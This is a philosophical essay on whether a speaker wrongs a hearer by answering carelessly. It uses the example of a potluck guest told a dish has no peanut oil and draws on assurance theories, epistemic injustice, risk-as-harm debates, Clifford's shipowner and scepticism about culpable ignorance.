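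Still, the extension is a substantive change. I usually know best what I am going to do, and I can make your expectation true by doing it. The woman can't make her answer about the dish true, and the guest could have asked the cook. So the extended principle should probably also require that the hearer was reasonable to rely on this speaker for this fact.

The principle also excludes much careless talk, such as a remark about who won a football match in 1987, unless someone is about to bet on it. It does cover the potluck case, even if the woman never thought about allergies, because it depends on what she had good reason to believe, and people who ask about peanut oil usually have a reason for asking.

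Lani Watson's book *The Right to Know* (2021) suggests epistemic rights as another basis for the guest's complaint. McGlynn (2023), in *Epistemic rights violations and epistemic injustice*, explains that these are rights to goods such as knowledge, truth and justification. Strictly speaking, they are rights that other people act, or refrain from acting, in ways that help someone get these goods. Watson follows the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld in distinguishing claims, which come with directed duties, from privileges. If I have a privilege to do something, I am free to do it, but nobody has a duty to help me.

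The guest is free to ask what is in the food, but this privilege doesn't oblige the woman to answer. She is free to stay silent, but he may still have a claim that she answer carefully if she answers at all. He could waive that claim by saying "just guess, I'm only curious", which in Hohfeld's terms exercises a power. Like Gardner, Watson allows that a person may be justified in breaching a duty to someone else. She calls a justified breach infringing a right, as opposed to violating it. For example, a person who shouts "this way!" in a fire without looking may be justified if there was no time to look.

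It is hard to say which epistemic rights people have. Watson holds that speakers have a right to be believed without prejudice, and McGlynn objects that they have no general right to be believed, only a right to as much credit as they are due. The guest's right must be narrowed in a similar way, from a right to a true answer to a right to a careful one, and we still need to explain why he has it. Watson bases rights on the value that people have as persons. As McGlynn points out, this doesn't explain why one person has a particular epistemic right that another lacks. For example, it doesn't explain why the guest has a right to a careful answer and a stranger at the next table, who is just as much a person, does not.

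A simpler explanation is that the woman exposed the guest to danger without good reason. Harris's roofing contractor, who throws material into the street without looking, owes care to anyone who might be walking below, although she has never spoken to them. On this view, careless speech is another way of putting people at risk, and the same duty would apply to a cook who mislabeled a jar.

Hardly anyone would deny that people have a duty to take care not to expose others to harm. But if a careless statement causes only a false belief, the duty covers it only if the false belief is itself a harm. Careless words also differ from a falling roof tile when they can hurt the hearer only if he decides to act on them. If a woman carelessly gives a guest a wrong answer, and he alone is responsible for deciding to act on it, it is not obvious that she exposed him to harm.

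### Does a speaker only supply evidence?

Some philosophers hold that what other people say is evidence like any other. On the reductive theory of testimony, which goes back to David Hume, a hearer is justified in believing what someone tells him only if his other beliefs justify him in thinking it is probably true. Faulkner likens this to reading a thermometer or trusting ice to hold one's weight. A person may be disappointed if the ice breaks, but the ice has not betrayed him.

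The reductive theory concerns what justifies the hearer's belief, but one could also use it to argue that the guest has only himself to blame. His evidence was that a woman at a party said "no", and he drew a stronger conclusion than that evidence supported.

One argument against this view is that hearers can refer challenges back to the speaker. In Nickel's example, a friend named Frost tells him that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If someone challenges this, Nickel can reply that Frost told him, without having to search the catalogue. If Frost had no basis for saying so, it seems right to criticise Frost. Benjamin McMyler argues that this would be hard to explain if Frost had only supplied evidence, because Nickel would then have to defend his own conclusion.

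But someone who thinks that words are only evidence can explain why Frost is responsible without mentioning an assurance. If I lend you a thermometer that I have never tested, and you use it to decide whether your child needs a doctor, you draw your own conclusion from the evidence it gives you. You may still be angry with me, because I should have foreseen how you would use it. Similarly, the woman at the potluck can wrong the guest by carelessly supplying bad evidence to someone who is likely to act on it. Saying that she only supplied evidence doesn't clear her unless she also has no duty of care over that evidence, and nothing in the theory of testimony supports that further claim.

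The two theories can also work together. Nickel describes an argument, found in Faulkner and Sanford Goldberg, that a speaker's accountability makes her words better evidence. She knows that the hearer may hold her to account, so she tries to say only what she can justify, and the hearer can consider this when deciding whether to believe her. A careless speaker benefits from the hearer's assumption that she, too, is trying to say only what she can justify.

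If the woman did let the guest down, it is harder to say whether she betrayed him. In *On the Risks of Resting Assured*, Hinchman (2017) imagines a hiker, Andrew, who asks his companion Bernice to carry a leaf he likes in her backpack. If she packs it too tightly because she doesn't realise how fragile it is, she is less competent than he thought, but it is hard to call that a betrayal. If she leaves it on the ground, confident that he will forget about it, she does betray him. The woman in version 3 falls somewhere in between. She never considered what the guest might need, so she neither disregarded his needs on purpose nor tried and failed to meet them.

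### Eavesdroppers, readers and doubters

A guest who asks, believes the answer and falls ill can have a complaint against the speaker on all of these accounts except the view that hearers alone are responsible for what they conclude. The accounts differ more about whether the speaker wrongs other people. The table shows whom a negligent speaker wrongs on each account, with Scanlon's principle extended to statements of fact.

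| Account | An eavesdropper | A reader of a published claim | A hearer who does not trust her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to trust (Hinchman) | No | Yes, if she meant to address readers like him | Doubtful, since he declined the invitation |
| Accountability for truth (Moran) | Probably not | Yes, if she addressed him | Probably |
| Due care (Scanlon, extended) | If she had good reason to expect him to rely on her and lose by it | On the same condition | Seldom, since she has less reason to expect reliance |
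| Epistemic rights (Watson) | Depends on whether he has a claim to her care | Depends on the same thing | Yes, if he has a claim to a careful answer |
| Not exposing others to risk | If the risk to him was foreseeable | If the risk to him was foreseeable | If her words foreseeably add to his risk |
| Hearer alone answers | No | No | No |

Hinchman counts everyone taking part in a conversation as an addressee unless something suggests otherwise, such as a wink at one of them. Few people at a dinner table are therefore eavesdroppers in his sense. A man eavesdropping from the next table can treat the woman's "no" as evidence of what she believes, but he can't hold her accountable for giving a reason.

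Jennifer Lackey thinks that assurance theories attach too much importance to the difference between addressees and eavesdroppers. In her example, from *Learning from Words* (2008), Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern, while Earl listens unseen. What Ben says is true and well founded, and Kate and Earl know the same amount about his reliability. Lackey concludes that they are equally justified in believing it, although Ben assured only Kate. Some assurance theorists add that an assurance justifies belief only if the speaker is reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Lackey replies that it is then unclear what the assurance itself contributes.

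A pair of cases in Hinchman's later paper suggests an answer. Aaron needs to find a campsite. Through binoculars, he lip-reads a wilderness guide named Bonnie muttering that it is to the north. He thinks she is reliable because guides find campsites by the smell of the fire. Bonnie has a sinus infection, but she is just as reliable by sight because she once worked as a fire-spotter. Aaron is right about the campsite and about Bonnie's reliability, but only by luck, so on Hinchman's view he lacks the reason he thinks he has. If she had looked at him and told him, and he had trusted her, his reason would have depended on her actual reliability rather than on his theory about it. The cases bring out a difference between trusting someone and reasoning about her. They don't clearly show that an eavesdropper can't trust the speaker, since Earl may simply believe Ben without any theory of how Ben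 finds things out.

In any case, Lackey's objection concerns whether a hearer's belief is justified, and a hearer may have a complaint even if his belief isn't justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports Goldberg's distinction between being entitled to hold someone responsible and being entitled to believe that he is responsible. If a teenager says that he will be home by midnight and isn't, his parents may hold him responsible even if they were never entitled to believe that he was responsible. Goldberg uses this against assurance theories of belief, because being entitled to hold a speaker responsible doesn't entitle anyone to believe her. A complaint needs only the entitlement to hold her responsible. Kate and Earl could be equally justified in believing Ben, and Kate might still be the only one who could say "But you told me!" if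 the story proved false.

Philosophers disagree about whether eavesdroppers have the same claim on a speaker as the person she addresses. McMyler compares eavesdroppers to people who overhear a promise and so can't demand that the promisor keep it. Lawlor gives them the same rights of challenge as addressees. Nickel cites survey evidence from Turri that people don't ordinarily let eavesdroppers refer challenges back to the speaker, but suggests that respondents may simply think it intrusive to question someone who wasn't speaking to you. That seems plausible, since Earl can't demand Ben's sources without admitting that he was listening. If the man at the next table is allergic too, he would do better to argue that the woman might well have expected someone nearby in a crowded canteen to act on what she said than to argue that she told him anything.

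Publication raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Suppose the woman puts her recipe online and describes it as safe for people with peanut allergies. A writer can address many people at once, such as the readers of a particular journal, in Hinchman's example. The difficulty is with readers she didn't have in mind. Hinchman compares a speaker who is unclear about her audience to a host who means to invite only the people on her block but posts the invitations where strangers will see them. The host may reasonably say that she didn't invite the strangers, but she has to take responsibility for leading them to think she did. This seems right, but she is responsible to them because she was careless about who would see the invitation, and the duties about risk and expectations explain that better than an invitation she never meant to give them.

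Goldberg's account of assertion avoids the problem of the intended audience. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, anyone who makes an assertion purports to meet the standards that would let an audience gain knowledge by accepting it, whoever is listening. This would treat readers, eavesdroppers and addressees alike. But Goldberg uses the account to explain why listeners owe speakers a proper assessment of what they say. Showing that a speaker owes the same care to everyone within earshot would take a further argument.

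A guest who distrusts the woman may ask the cook instead, in which case her carelessness does him little harm. Hinchman would normally say that the guest slighted her by refusing her invitation to trust her. But he also holds that trust is unreasonable when the speaker is unreliable on the subject, so she can't complain much. Suppose instead that the guest doubts her but still gives her answer some weight. He notices that the dish smells of sesame, decides she is probably right, and eats. He has used her "no" as evidence, as an eavesdropper would, so he can't say she betrayed his trust. On Moran's account, she still made herself accountable to him for the truth when she answered. And if he wouldn't have eaten without her answer, she also exposed him to a risk she could have avoided by admitting she didn't know.

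## What does the hearer lose, and is he wronged if the claim turns out true?

In version 3, where the woman never thinks to check, the guest falls ill and has clearly lost something. He was already worse off before he ate, because he was nearly certain of something false. In version 5, he stays well and his belief is true. If her careless answer still left him worse off, either he lost something as a believer or the danger was itself a loss, even though no harm followed.

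### Six things the guest might lose

Whether the guest is worse off depends on what would have happened otherwise. The fairest comparison is with a case where the woman says "I don't know, ask the cook", since a careful speaker in her position would have said that.

The most obvious loss is a false belief. The guest has one in version 3. He has the same one in version 4, where the woman trusted a misprinted label, and none in version 5. So a false belief may come from bad luck as well as from carelessness.

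He may also be surer than he should be. A guest who believes a flat "no" may be reasonable, because people who answer such questions flatly usually know. But in versions 3 and 5, the speaker has no grounds for the answer, and the guest doesn't know that. This matters because his confidence affects what he does. He would go and find the cook if he thought the odds were even, but he eats the food because he is nearly sure.

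That points to another loss, which is that he stops inquiring too early. In version 3 the cook would have told him the truth. In version 5 the cook would have confirmed what he already believes, and he would then have known it. Most philosophers deny that a belief true only by luck is knowledge, so he has only a true belief where he could have had knowledge. Perhaps he should mind this a little, because a true belief without support is easy to lose. If another guest says she can smell peanuts, someone who has asked the cook has a reason to keep his belief. If there was nobody else to ask, he lost nothing by stopping early.

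A careless answer can also take away knowledge the hearer already has. Suppose the guest saw the cook pour from a bottle of peanut oil, but the woman sounds so certain that he decides he misread the label. He is then worse off than if he hadn't asked. Even if she only shakes his confidence, he may no longer be sure enough to count as knowing. This can't happen in version 5, because he can't have known that the dish contained peanut oil when it didn't.

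If he later finds out what she did, he may trust her less. That is hardly a loss, since she deserved less trust than he gave her, but he does lose something if he becomes warier of everyone, including the cook. *Harms and Wrongs in Epistemic Practice* (Barker, Crerar and Goetze 2018) summarises Heidi Grasswick's work on a much larger version of this problem. Scientific experts may have failed a marginalised community so badly that its members can't responsibly trust them. Members may then stop engaging with expert inquiry altogether, which makes similar failures more likely. In version 5, the guest's trust in the woman grows when it should shrink, because he was happy with her answer and will probably ask her again.

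Finally, he may pass the error on. This is mostly a loss to other people, such as his allergic sister, who eats the dish because he told her it was safe. His own loss is that his word is less reliable than he thinks, and he has vouched for something he can't support.

### Fricker on being wronged as a knower

These losses all depend on circumstances, such as whether there was a cook to ask. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes a harm that is supposed to be part of the wrong itself. Her main topic is testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells one of her examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Ripley had something to do with her fiancé's disappearance, because he has rings that her fiancé told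 her he would never take off. The fiancé's father, Herbert Greenleaf, dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

According to Fricker, Greenleaf wrongs Marge in her capacity as a knower. The primary harm is that he degrades her by treating her at most as an object from which he might glean information, rather than as someone who can inform him. Dunne and Kotsonis compare this to inferring a tree's age from its growth rings. Secondary harms are further effects, which can be practical, as when a prejudiced jury convicts an innocent defendant, or epistemic, as when a person loses confidence in what she knows because others keep disbelieving her.

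At the potluck the speaker lets down the hearer, whereas Greenleaf is a hearer who wrongs a speaker, but the secondary harms are much the same. The guest's illness is a practical harm, and if he stops believing his own eyes about the bottle, he suffers almost exactly the loss of confidence that Fricker describes.

The primary harm is harder to find at the potluck. Fricker holds that a hearer who misjudges a speaker's credibility without prejudice does the speaker no ethical or epistemic harm. The woman has no prejudice against the guest, and she isn't judging his credibility at all. Perrine, in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, suggests that one can harm someone as a knower without prejudice, so her lack of prejudice may not settle the matter. But something in version 3 would still have to resemble degradation. A liar treats the guest's mind as something to manipulate,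 and the woman in version 2, who doesn't care whether she is right, at least treats his question as unworthy of a proper answer. The woman in version 3 sincerely tries to answer it, so although she lets him down, it would be a stretch to say that she treats him as an object.

Fricker's reason for caring about the primary harm is easier to apply. She thinks the capacity to give knowledge to others is one side of the human capacity for reason. The capacity to receive it is presumably another, and Grasswick's cases, as Barker and colleagues describe them, concern people wronged as receivers. So the guest has something important at stake when he asks a question. But Grasswick has in mind a long history of failures towards a whole group, and one careless answer at a party is a much smaller matter.

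### Wrongs without harm, and harm without a wrong

The woman in version 5 may have wronged the guest even if she does him no epistemic harm. Dunne and Kotsonis argue that epistemic wrongs can occur without epistemic harm, though they consider only cases of epistemic injustice. In their main example, a white, middle-aged hospital consultant tells a patient from a marginalised group that she needs a spinal operation. She refuses, partly because she thinks nobody should trust men like him. Dunne and Kotsonis say she wrongs him as a giver of knowledge but leaves him no worse off as a knower, since there is no widespread prejudice against such doctors. He may even gain if the hospital's director hears how hard he tried to persuade her and promotes him.

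Meluvor (2025), in *Against Epistemic Harm*, objects that this doesn't work on Fricker's own account. For her, treating someone as less than a giver of knowledge is the harm, so the consultant suffers it whatever happens to his career. Meluvor agrees that people can be wronged without being harmed, and discusses a clearer example from James Woodward. A racist salesperson refuses to sell a Black customer a ticket for a flight that then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saves the customer's life but still wrongs them. The guest in version 5 is also unharmed. However, everyone already agrees that racial discrimination wrongs its victims, while the wrongness of a careless truth is in dispute.

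Dunne and Kotsonis also hold that, in cases of epistemic injustice, epistemic harm requires an epistemic wrong. They consider a possible counterexample in which Meera, who is proud of her nationality, freely acts as a spokesperson for her compatriots, and her audience stops seeing her as an individual with views of her own. Perhaps nobody wronged her, since she chose the role, but Dunne and Kotsonis conclude that treating her as interchangeable with her compatriots is still a wrong, whoever is responsible for it. They think they can't find a counterexample because Fricker's definition of the primary harm ties it to a wrong.

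Meluvor replies that Fricker herself gives a counterexample. Matilda has told so many lies that people no longer believe her. On Fricker's account, they harm her as a knower but don't wrong her, because she has given them good reason to doubt her. Dunne and Kotsonis could answer that Matilda suffers no injustice and so falls outside their claim. That would save the claim but make it nearly empty, because if an injustice is by definition a wrong, any harm that is part of one comes with a wrong.

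The claim can't apply to testimony in general, because an honest, well-grounded mistake can do epistemic harm without wronging anyone. In version 4 the guest is as badly misled as in version 3, but if the woman owed him only care, she did him no wrong. The manufacturer may have wronged him by misprinting the label, so suppose instead that the label was correct when it was printed, and some peanut oil got into the bottle through a fault that no reasonable inspection would have found. Nobody was careless, but the guest still has a false belief about his dinner. He was wronged only if the woman owed him the truth, as Moran's talk of accountability suggests. Dunne and Kotsonis can accept all this, since they leave open whether epistemic harm outside epistemic injustice requires a wrong.

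### A numerical illustration

Simple arithmetic clarifies how the guest in version 5 is better off and how he is worse off. A person's credence in a claim is his confidence in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. One way to measure his inaccuracy is to square the difference between his credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score means he is more accurate.

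Suppose, using figures chosen only for illustration, that the evidence supports to degree 0.5 the claim that the dish contains no peanut oil, and that the guest's credence in the claim is also 0.5. The woman's confident "no" then raises his credence to 0.95.

Let *p* be the probability of the claim on the evidence, and *c* the guest's credence. If the claim is true, his squared error is (1 − *c*)², and if it is false, his squared error is *c*². His expected error weights these by their probabilities:

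*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p* − 2*pc* + *c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the error he can expect even if his confidence matches the evidence, because the evidence leaves the question open. The term (*c* − *p*)² is the extra error he can expect from being more or less confident than the evidence warrants.

| | Credence 0.5 | Credence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error if the claim is true | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
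| Squared error if the claim is false | 0.25 | 0.9025 |
| Expected squared error | 0.25 | 0.4525 |

Believing her therefore raises the guest's expected error from 0.25 to 0.4525. But the claim is true in version 5, so he ends up better off, with his actual error falling from 0.25 to 0.0025.

The expected error depends on whose evidence one uses. The guest has heard a flat "no", and if such answers are right 95% of the time, his evidence supports a credence of 0.95 and an expected error of 0.0475. Someone who knows that the woman had no real basis for her answer would calculate the guest's expected error as 0.4525. The guest can't see that he is worse off in expectation, but the woman could have seen it if she had thought about her grounds.

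Careless speech can improve a hearer's expected accuracy. Suppose nine out of ten dishes at the potluck contain no peanut oil, but neither the guest nor the woman knows this. On that evidence *p* is 0.9, and the guest's expected error falls from 0.25 to 0.0925 when her careless "no" raises his confidence that the dish is safe from 0.5 to 0.95. He may still wish that she had kept quiet, because at 0.5 he would have asked the cook, whereas at 0.95 he eats, with one chance in ten that the dish contains peanut oil. Squared error counts mistakes in either direction equally, but he would much rather miss a good dish than end up in hospital.

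### Is being at risk a harm in itself?

If the woman harmed the guest in version 5, it was presumably by putting him at risk. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, tests this idea on a more dramatic case. While a woman sleeps, her housemate points a revolver at her and plays Russian roulette. The gun doesn't fire, and the housemate never does it again. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian, who never notices her. The housemate and the driver both behave terribly, but it is less obvious that they harm anyone.

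Claire Finkelstein thinks risk can be a harm. As Bowen presents her view, people want not to be at risk, and frustrating their desires can make them worse off. This seems to fit the guest, who asked about peanut oil because he didn't want to take the risk.

Stephen Perry objects that people can want almost anything, including danger, so risk would not harm everyone exposed to it. John Oberdiek points out that considering what people would want if they knew all the facts does not help, because they would then know whether the harm would occur, and there would be no risk left to want or avoid. A fully informed guest in version 5 would know that the dish was safe and happily eat it.

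Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer both objections. If someone doesn't mind being at risk, Finkelstein can accept that the risk doesn't harm him. A person can also know all about a risk without knowing how it will turn out. In Bowen's example, a man wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know that he has developed an allergy that gives him a reaction half the time. If he knew about the allergy, he might well refuse the pie, even though he still couldn't tell whether this slice would make him ill.

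But Bowen has another objection. Suppose Dan wants it to snow only so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he never goes, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, most people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm. The guest in version 5 wanted to be safe from peanut oil so that he wouldn't fall ill, and he didn't fall ill. This seems right to me of most people, though perhaps not of everyone. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, still defends the view that unwanted risks can harm people, while acknowledging that it is widely unpopular.

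Oberdiek explains the harm of imposing a risk in terms of autonomy, a person's ability to choose among worthwhile options. He compares it to laying a trap, which takes away the option of stepping there safely even if nobody steps on it. According to Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), he wants to show why imposing a risk is wrong even when no injury follows, so he can't appeal to the victim's distress at finding out.

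Bowen doubts that the roulette player takes any option from a woman who is asleep. The guest is awake and making a choice, so Oberdiek's account fits his case better. But in version 5 there is no trap, since he can safely eat the dish, and he is still free to ask the cook. The woman he asked took away his chance to choose with a fair idea of the odds. That may well be a loss of control over his life, but it is odd to make the harm depend on it. Suppose he had asked on behalf of his two-year-old. Bowen points out that very young children have no autonomy to frustrate, so on Oberdiek's account the risk would not harm the child, although it would be at least as serious as the risk to the guest.

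Bowen's most general objection to counting risk as a harm concerns people who go on to suffer the injury they were at risk of. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 0.5 chance of electrocution and another to a 0.25 chance, and both receive the same shock. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm and the risks add 50 and 25, the totals are 150 and 125. But the two people seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein replies that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. Bowen answers that the shock would then make one person worse off by 50 and the other by 75, although it was the same shock.

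Rowe also denies that risk is a harm. He imagines that Beth presses a button that will get Adam shot if ball number 13 comes up in a draw, and that a perfect predictor already knows it won't. Someone who was looking after Adam's interests and knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. Similarly, a friend who knew that the dish was safe wouldn't bother to protect the guest from the woman's answer. One could reply that the friend's knowledge removes the risk only from her point of view, and that the guest was still at risk on the evidence the woman had. Rowe thinks that neither kind of risk affects a person's interests, which seems to me the better view. The guest in version 5 was lucky, and it is hard to say what he lost through the woman's answer, except perhaps his chance to know.

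### Wronged but unharmed

The woman may still have wronged him. Bowen thinks risk matters morally even though it isn't a harm, and that people owe it to one another not to impose risks of harm. On this view, she wronged the lucky guest without harming him. The view also implies that a guess about peanut oil can be a serious wrong even if it is right, while a guess about whether the dish contains coriander usually isn't.

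One argument against this is that the guest got what he asked for. He wanted to know whether the dish contained peanut oil, and the woman gave him the right answer. Someone whose parcel arrives intact can hardly complain that the courier drove carelessly.

I don't find this convincing, because the guest can have a complaint before anyone knows whether she was right. Suppose he is about to eat when she remarks that she has no idea what the cook used. He can already object that she should have said so. If the cook then tells him there is no peanut oil, he will be relieved, but he has no reason to withdraw the objection, because what she did when she answered hasn't changed. Likewise, the sleeping woman in Bowen's case still has a complaint after someone opens the revolver and finds that the chamber was empty.

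She risked the guest's health and not that of a person at another table, so his complaint is more than a criticism of her habits, which anyone could make. A stronger objection is that she breached no duty if she owed him truth and not care. I think she owed him care, because she can control how carefully she answers much better than whether she is right. If she owed him only truth, she would also have wronged him by trusting a misprinted label but not by guessing correctly, which seems strange.

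The guest in version 5 can reasonably expect an apology, but he has no hospital bill for her to pay. Legal claims usually fail without harm. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. But David McCarthy has suggested that our practices of compensation may reflect a norm of holding people liable for the risks they impose. Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein have criticised closely related ideas as incompatible with negligence law, and Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's theory against their objections in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* The moral complaint doesn't depend on this dispute, since one person can owe another an apology without owing him money.

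### Disbelieved answers and harmless falsehoods

A guest who doesn't believe the woman may escape harm through his own caution, rather than through luck as in version 5. If her answer leaves his credence at 0.5, his actual and expected errors both stay at 0.25, and he goes to ask the cook. She has done him no epistemic harm. But if there was an 80% chance when she spoke that he would believe her, his expected error at that moment was 0.8 × 0.4525 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.412. She still risked his health, and he may have slightly more to complain about than the guest in version 5, since he had to do the checking himself.

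The complaint is weaker if he was never going to believe her, perhaps because she is a notorious know-all whom everyone at the table ignores. Then she hardly puts him at risk, and if she wrongs him at all, it must be because she gave him an assurance that she couldn't support.

Distrust can also make a hearer worse off. Suppose the woman's careless answer is true, but the guest trusts her so little that it lowers his credence from 0.5 to 0.3. His actual error rises from 0.25 to 0.49. If he distrusts her out of prejudice, they may wrong each other, she by answering carelessly and he by disbelieving her. Meluvor recounts Jeremy Wanderer's example of a swimmer who ignores a lifeguard's shark warning out of prejudice and dies. The swimmer suffers the practical harm, but he wrongs the lifeguard.

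A harmless falsehood is in some ways the opposite of a lucky truth. Suppose the dish does contain peanut oil and the guest believes the woman's "no", but he has no allergy and was only curious about the recipe. His squared error rises to 0.9025, the worst figure in the table, but the dish does him no harm.

Whether the false belief harms him depends on what makes a life go better or worse. If only pleasure and pain matter, it harms him only if it causes trouble later. If satisfying desires matters, it may harm him, because he wanted to know. But if he wanted to know only so that he could cook the dish at home, and he never does, then Bowen's point about Dan and the snow applies to him too. The false belief is clearly a harm only if knowledge or true belief is good in itself. Meluvor similarly argues that most theories of well-being would not count Fricker's primary harm as a harm, and concludes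 that epistemic injustice had better not depend on it. A complaint about careless speech likewise shouldn't depend on a particular theory of well-being, since philosophers disagree about which is right.

Whether she wronged him depends more on what she had reason to expect. If she knew he was only curious, a careless answer is a small lapse at most. If she had no idea why he was asking, she took the same risk as in version 3, and he was lucky not to have an allergy. A careless truth told to an allergic guest can therefore be a more serious wrong than a careless falsehood about an old football match, even though only the falsehood leaves anyone with a mistaken belief.

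## Can a speaker be at fault without meaning to mislead?

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knows the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and he wonders whether he should pay for an overhaul. But he tells himself that she has come through many storms and that Providence will protect such unfortunate families. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

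Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner sincerely believed that the ship was sound, but Clifford thinks this is no defence, because his evidence gave him "no right to believe" it. Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages, and says that this would reduce the owner's guilt "not one jot". He argues that an action is right or wrong once it is done, and that the lucky owner has merely not been found out. By the same reasoning, the woman at the potluck is as guilty in version 5, where her unchecked answer is true, as in version 3, where it puts the guest in hospital.

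Clifford's other example is closer to careless speech. On an island, a group of agitators publicly accuse the followers of an unpopular religion of stealing children to teach them its doctrines. A commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the agitators could easily have discovered this by investigating fairly. The agitators believed what they published. Clifford says they would have been just as dishonourable if a better investigation had later proved them right.

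One might object that the wrong in these cases lies in what people did, not in what they believed. The shipowner could have been certain that his ship was sound and still had her examined before risking other people's lives on her. Clifford accepts that the actions were wrong, but he thinks we must condemn the beliefs too, because a man who is already convinced can't investigate fairly. He concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. One can reject that rule and still think that careless speech is wrong. Even if the woman can't help believing that the dish contains no peanut oil, she can choose not to tell the guest so.

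Clifford is less useful on whom she wrongs. He thinks that a careless believer does a great wrong "towards Man" by becoming credulous and making others so, much as a thief harms society even if his victim never misses the money. On this view, everyone would have the same complaint, including people who were not at the party.

Unlike the shipowner, the woman in version 3 never had any doubts to suppress. Clifford stresses that the shipowner suppressed his "knowingly and willingly". Some philosophers think her lack of doubt is enough to excuse her.

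### The sceptical argument

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman are the best-known defenders of an argument against blaming people for wrongs they commit unknowingly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* presents it in detail, and its main steps are these:

1. If someone doesn't know that she is doing wrong, she is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing.
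2. People can't choose at will what they know. So she is to blame for not knowing only if she is to blame for something she did or failed to do earlier, such as skipping an inquiry.
3. If she didn't know that this earlier conduct was wrong, step 1 applies to it too, and we have to look further back.
4. She is therefore to blame only if we eventually reach something she did while consciously believing that it was wrong.
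5. People seldom do such things, or at least we can seldom tell that they have.

If all this is right, most of our blame for careless behaviour is unjustified.

Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defends step 1 both for people who are ignorant of ordinary facts and for people who are ignorant of what morality requires. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999) gives a simple example of the first kind, in which a walker named Ed strays onto private land. If he carelessly missed clear signs, he is to blame. If he watched for signs and there were none to see, he isn't, even if finding out would have been easy. Suppose someone has put a map of the property lines in Ed's backpack without telling him. He need only open the bag, but he has no reason to look. Similarly, if the cook's bottle of peanut oil is on the counter behind the woman, she can't be blamed for failing to turn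 round unless something should have prompted her to.

Rosen's view of Ed's case sounds like common sense, because it allows that Ed would be culpable if he had been careless about the signs. Steps 3 and 4 are more radical. If it never occurred to Ed to look for signs, the sceptic asks whether he is to blame for that too. To blame the woman in version 3, the sceptic needs to find a moment when she knew she was doing wrong. Perhaps a friend once told her to be more careful with questions about food, and she thought she ought to but deliberately didn't bother. But most careless people have probably never had such a moment, because they have never thought about whether they should be more careful.

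Matt King complains that an early paper by Zimmerman considers only negligent people who had previously thought about the possible harm, and so leaves out most negligence. King still thinks that negligent people are not responsible for the harm they cause, because negligence is so similar to mere inadvertence.

The sceptics have different reasons for step 5. Zimmerman and Neil Levy think people rarely choose to stay ignorant while judging that they shouldn't. Rosen thinks we can hardly ever know whether someone did. *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) points out that this is a further premise, which Rosen adds to his claim about what blame requires. Rosen has in mind the difference between akrasia and ordinary weakness of will. An akratic person acts while still fully convinced that he shouldn't, whereas a weak-willed person loses that conviction when the time comes to act and persuades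 himself that what he would rather do is just as reasonable.

Clifford's shipowner is an almost perfect example of ordinary weakness of will. He thought that perhaps he ought to have the ship overhauled, then talked himself out of it. The sceptic can't clearly blame even him, unless the shipowner also thought at some point that he shouldn't be talking himself out of it and carried on anyway. I take this as a reason to doubt step 4, since a man who silences his doubts because repairs are expensive seems blameworthy whether or not he ever disapproved of himself.

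The argument doesn't apply only to negligence. In *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, Björnsson describes Vera, who knows that a vase may be standing on the other side of a museum door. She thinks she is entitled to risk breaking it, since the museum shouldn't leave fragile things there. She seems clearly to blame, but on the sceptic's view that depends on whether she earlier took what she believed was an unjustifiable risk of reaching the wrong moral conclusion. Similarly, a speaker may knowingly guess at an answer because she thinks people who ask questions at parties should expect guesses, and a liar may see nothing wrong with lying. Anyone who uses the argument to excuse the woman in version 3 will also have to excuse many reckless speakers and some liars.

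Robison (2017), in *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, accepts for the sake of argument that blame must trace back to an akratic act, but rejects Rosen's conclusion. He argues that Rosen's doubts would commit us to a much wider scepticism, covering praise as well as blame. This is a good answer to the version of step 5 that concerns what we can know, but it doesn't help if Zimmerman and Levy are right that akratic acts are rare.

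### "But you should have thought"

People who break things often say "I just didn't think", and the usual reply is "But you should have thought". Greenberg's *But What Does that Say About Me?* traces a well-known defence of this reply to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart holds that we may punish someone only if she had the normal capacities to do what the law requires and a fair opportunity to use them. For Hart, these capacities include thinking before acting and telling dangerous situations from harmless ones. If a person had them, she could have avoided the harm even though the danger didn't occur to her.

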